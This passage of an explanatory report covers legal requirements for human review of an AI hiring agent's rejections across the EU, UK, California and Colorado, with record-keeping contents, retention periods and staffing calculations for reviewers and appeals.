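In 2019 the ICO warned that a decision might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the software and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Colorado's August draft treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, but this is a weak sign, since a reviewer can reverse a good decision without reading the file. An employer whose reviewers reversed few decisions but caught most planted errors would have better evidence of meaningful review than one whose reviewers simply reversed more often.

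### Records that can show oversight

A basic log might show that a recruiter approved a rejection at 14:02:10 and that the email went out one second later. This shows the order of events, but not whether the recruiter could have refused.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, explains that answering a factual question with legal consequences requires a record with labels that connect events to legal categories. The record must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at the time or which output came from which source.

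To establish that a human could intervene, the record must show that the reviewer had the authority to stop the action and enough time to do so. To establish that protected data left the company, it must identify the type of data and show that the recipient was outside the company. A tamper-proof log isn't enough, because it proves only that nobody changed the entries.

In the hiring agent's log, the label on a rejection email might be "proposed rejection", to distinguish the email from a calendar change. The relation would link the email to the recruiter's decision, and the decision to the version of the application that the recruiter read. These links also help the employer reverse mistakes, because it can find every action that relied on a faulty summary.

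Janssen's deliberately narrow, logical argument shows that some facts can't be recovered from a log that doesn't contain them. A detailed record can still be false, and Janssen doesn't claim that the EU AI Act requires any particular format. A planned experiment will give three panels of experts either bare logs, logs that show where information came from, or fully labelled records. The July report contains no results, so it isn't yet clear how much experts could work out from ordinary logs. But the extra details are easy to record at an approval gate, so an employer has no reason to wait for the results.

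For each reviewed rejection, it should keep:

- the application, the agent's summary and mark, and the version of the agent;
- the reviewer's identity, training and authority at the time;
- when the proposal arrived, what the reviewer opened, and when the rejection took effect;
- the reviewer's first view, final decision and reasons;
- anything the applicant submitted, and later actions that relied on the decision.

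Colorado's August draft required much of this for reviews on request. The October draft also required employers to name the sources of the personal data they used. Crenshaw objects that this may be impossible for companies with many vendors. The objection has some merit for large data brokers, but an employer needs to know where a wrong date came from to get it corrected at the source.

Even a complete record can't prove that a recruiter was paying attention, so the results of planted-error tests from the same period are worth keeping with it.

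The laws set different retention periods:

| Rule | What the employer keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for hiring | Automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| EU and UK GDPR | Personal data in review records | No fixed period, but no longer than necessary |
| California privacy regulations | Consumers' requests and its responses | At least 24 months |
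| California civil rights regulations | Employment records, including data from automated decision systems | At least four years |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Records needed to show compliance | At least three years after the decision |

An employer can't simply keep everything for four years everywhere, because in Dublin and London it has to justify the period it chooses, for example by how long an applicant has to bring a claim.

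The date of each decision also determines which rules apply. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new British rules don't apply retroactively, so a London rejection from January 2026 still falls under the old Article 22.

### The hiring agent in four places

The table applies the rules to the agent's main actions from January 2027. For actions marked "threshold", the employer may choose which cases a person sees beforehand.

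| Action | Place | Rule | Gate or threshold | Reviewer | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an application | All four | Usually none for the summary alone | Threshold, plus random checks | Recruiter | Application, summary, agent version |
| Reject, or rank below the cut-off | EU | GDPR, Article 22 | Mandatory gate, unless an exception applies | Recruiter, before the rejection | What the recruiter read, first view, reasons |
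| Reject, or rank below the cut-off | UK | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Threshold, then review on request; gate for most decisions based on sensitive data | Someone able to change the result | Notice, applicant's case, outcome |
| Reject, or rank below the cut-off | California | Privacy regulations | Threshold, with an appeal or opt-out unless the hiring exception applies | Someone who understands the output and can overturn the decision | Notice, request, outcome; test results if the employer uses the exception |
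| Reject, or rank below the cut-off | Colorado | SB 26-189 | Threshold, then review on request where commercially reasonable | Trained person, preferably not the first decision-maker | Explanation, evidence, times, reasons |
| Book an interview | All four | Usually none | Threshold | Nobody, unless the candidate can't make any slot | Calendar changes |
| Send files to a new supplier | All four | Data protection and security rules, without a required approval | Mandatory gate, by the employer's choice | Data protection or security staff | Recipient, data, approval |

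One design can cover most of this. A recruiter reads every application before the agent rejects anyone, and a second person hears appeals without using AI. Colorado's August draft prohibited the use of AI in appeals, and Staney reports that the rules adopted in November do too. The employer loses little by following the same rule in the other three places. Answering every appeal within a month meets both Colorado's 45-day limit and the GDPR's normal deadline for responding to requests.

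Some parts still have to differ by location. An employer in Denver has to give explanations without being asked, and one in California has to give the detailed advance notice that Zweifel-Keegan describes. In Dublin, appeals can replace the gate only under an exception in Article 22. From December 2027, the Dublin employer will also need a competent person to oversee the agent as a whole.

The British requirements may become more specific. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected the ICO to finalise its guidance later in 2026, ahead of its statutory code.

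### How many reviewers the employer needs

At the employer with 2,000 proposed rejections a week, reading each file for six minutes takes 200 hours. If each recruiter can spend 25 hours a week on reviews, the employer needs eight recruiters. If one of them is off sick for a week, 250 rejections have to wait, because the agent can't send them without approval.

Hearing appeals takes much less time. If 5% of the 2,000 applicants appeal and each case takes 20 minutes, the 100 appeals take about 33 hours, which is work for two people.

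The UK allows this cheaper route if the employer provides the required safeguards and handles sensitive data properly. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Colorado also allows it if the employer provides the explanations. California lets a business offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, and requires neither if the hiring exception applies.

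The EU allows employers to reject applicants without human review only under one of the exceptions to Article 22 of the GDPR. An employer that rejects more than 100,000 people a year has a better argument that automation is necessary than one with 400 applicants. But a regulator could point out that eight recruiters could read all of the larger employer's files.

Many wronged people never appeal, so a process that relies on appeals will miss their cases. Most don't know that the agent left something out. Others have found another job or don't want to annoy an employer they may apply to again.

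The harm from this depends on how many wrongly rejected applicants don't appeal. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 rejections are mistaken, one in five of the wrongly rejected applicants appeals, and the appeal reviewers correct three-quarters of the mistakes they see. Suppose also that recruiters who read every file beforehand catch half of the mistakes. A third option is to review the 500 rejections most likely to be wrong, which in this example contain half of the mistakes, and then hear appeals.

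| Method | Hours a week | People | Mistakes corrected, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 33 | 2 | 6 |
| Riskiest 500 beforehand, then appeals | 83 | 4 | 14 or 15 |
| Every rejection beforehand | 200 | 8 | 20 |
| Every rejection beforehand, then appeals | 233 | 10 | 23 |

Appeals correct the most mistakes per hour, but 34 people remain wrongly rejected. The last row also matters in Denver, where an employer may have to offer a review on request even after a recruiter has read the file.

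Better explanations could lead more wrongly rejected applicants to appeal. If half of them appealed instead of a fifth, the reviewers would correct 15 mistakes instead of six. Better explanations might also prompt more appeals from people the employer rejected correctly. But even if the total number of appeals doubled to 200, reviewing them would take 67 hours and three people.

An employer that relies on appeals should also reread 100 randomly chosen unchallenged rejections each week. This takes about ten hours a week, and after a few months the employer will know roughly how many wrongly rejected applicants don't appeal.
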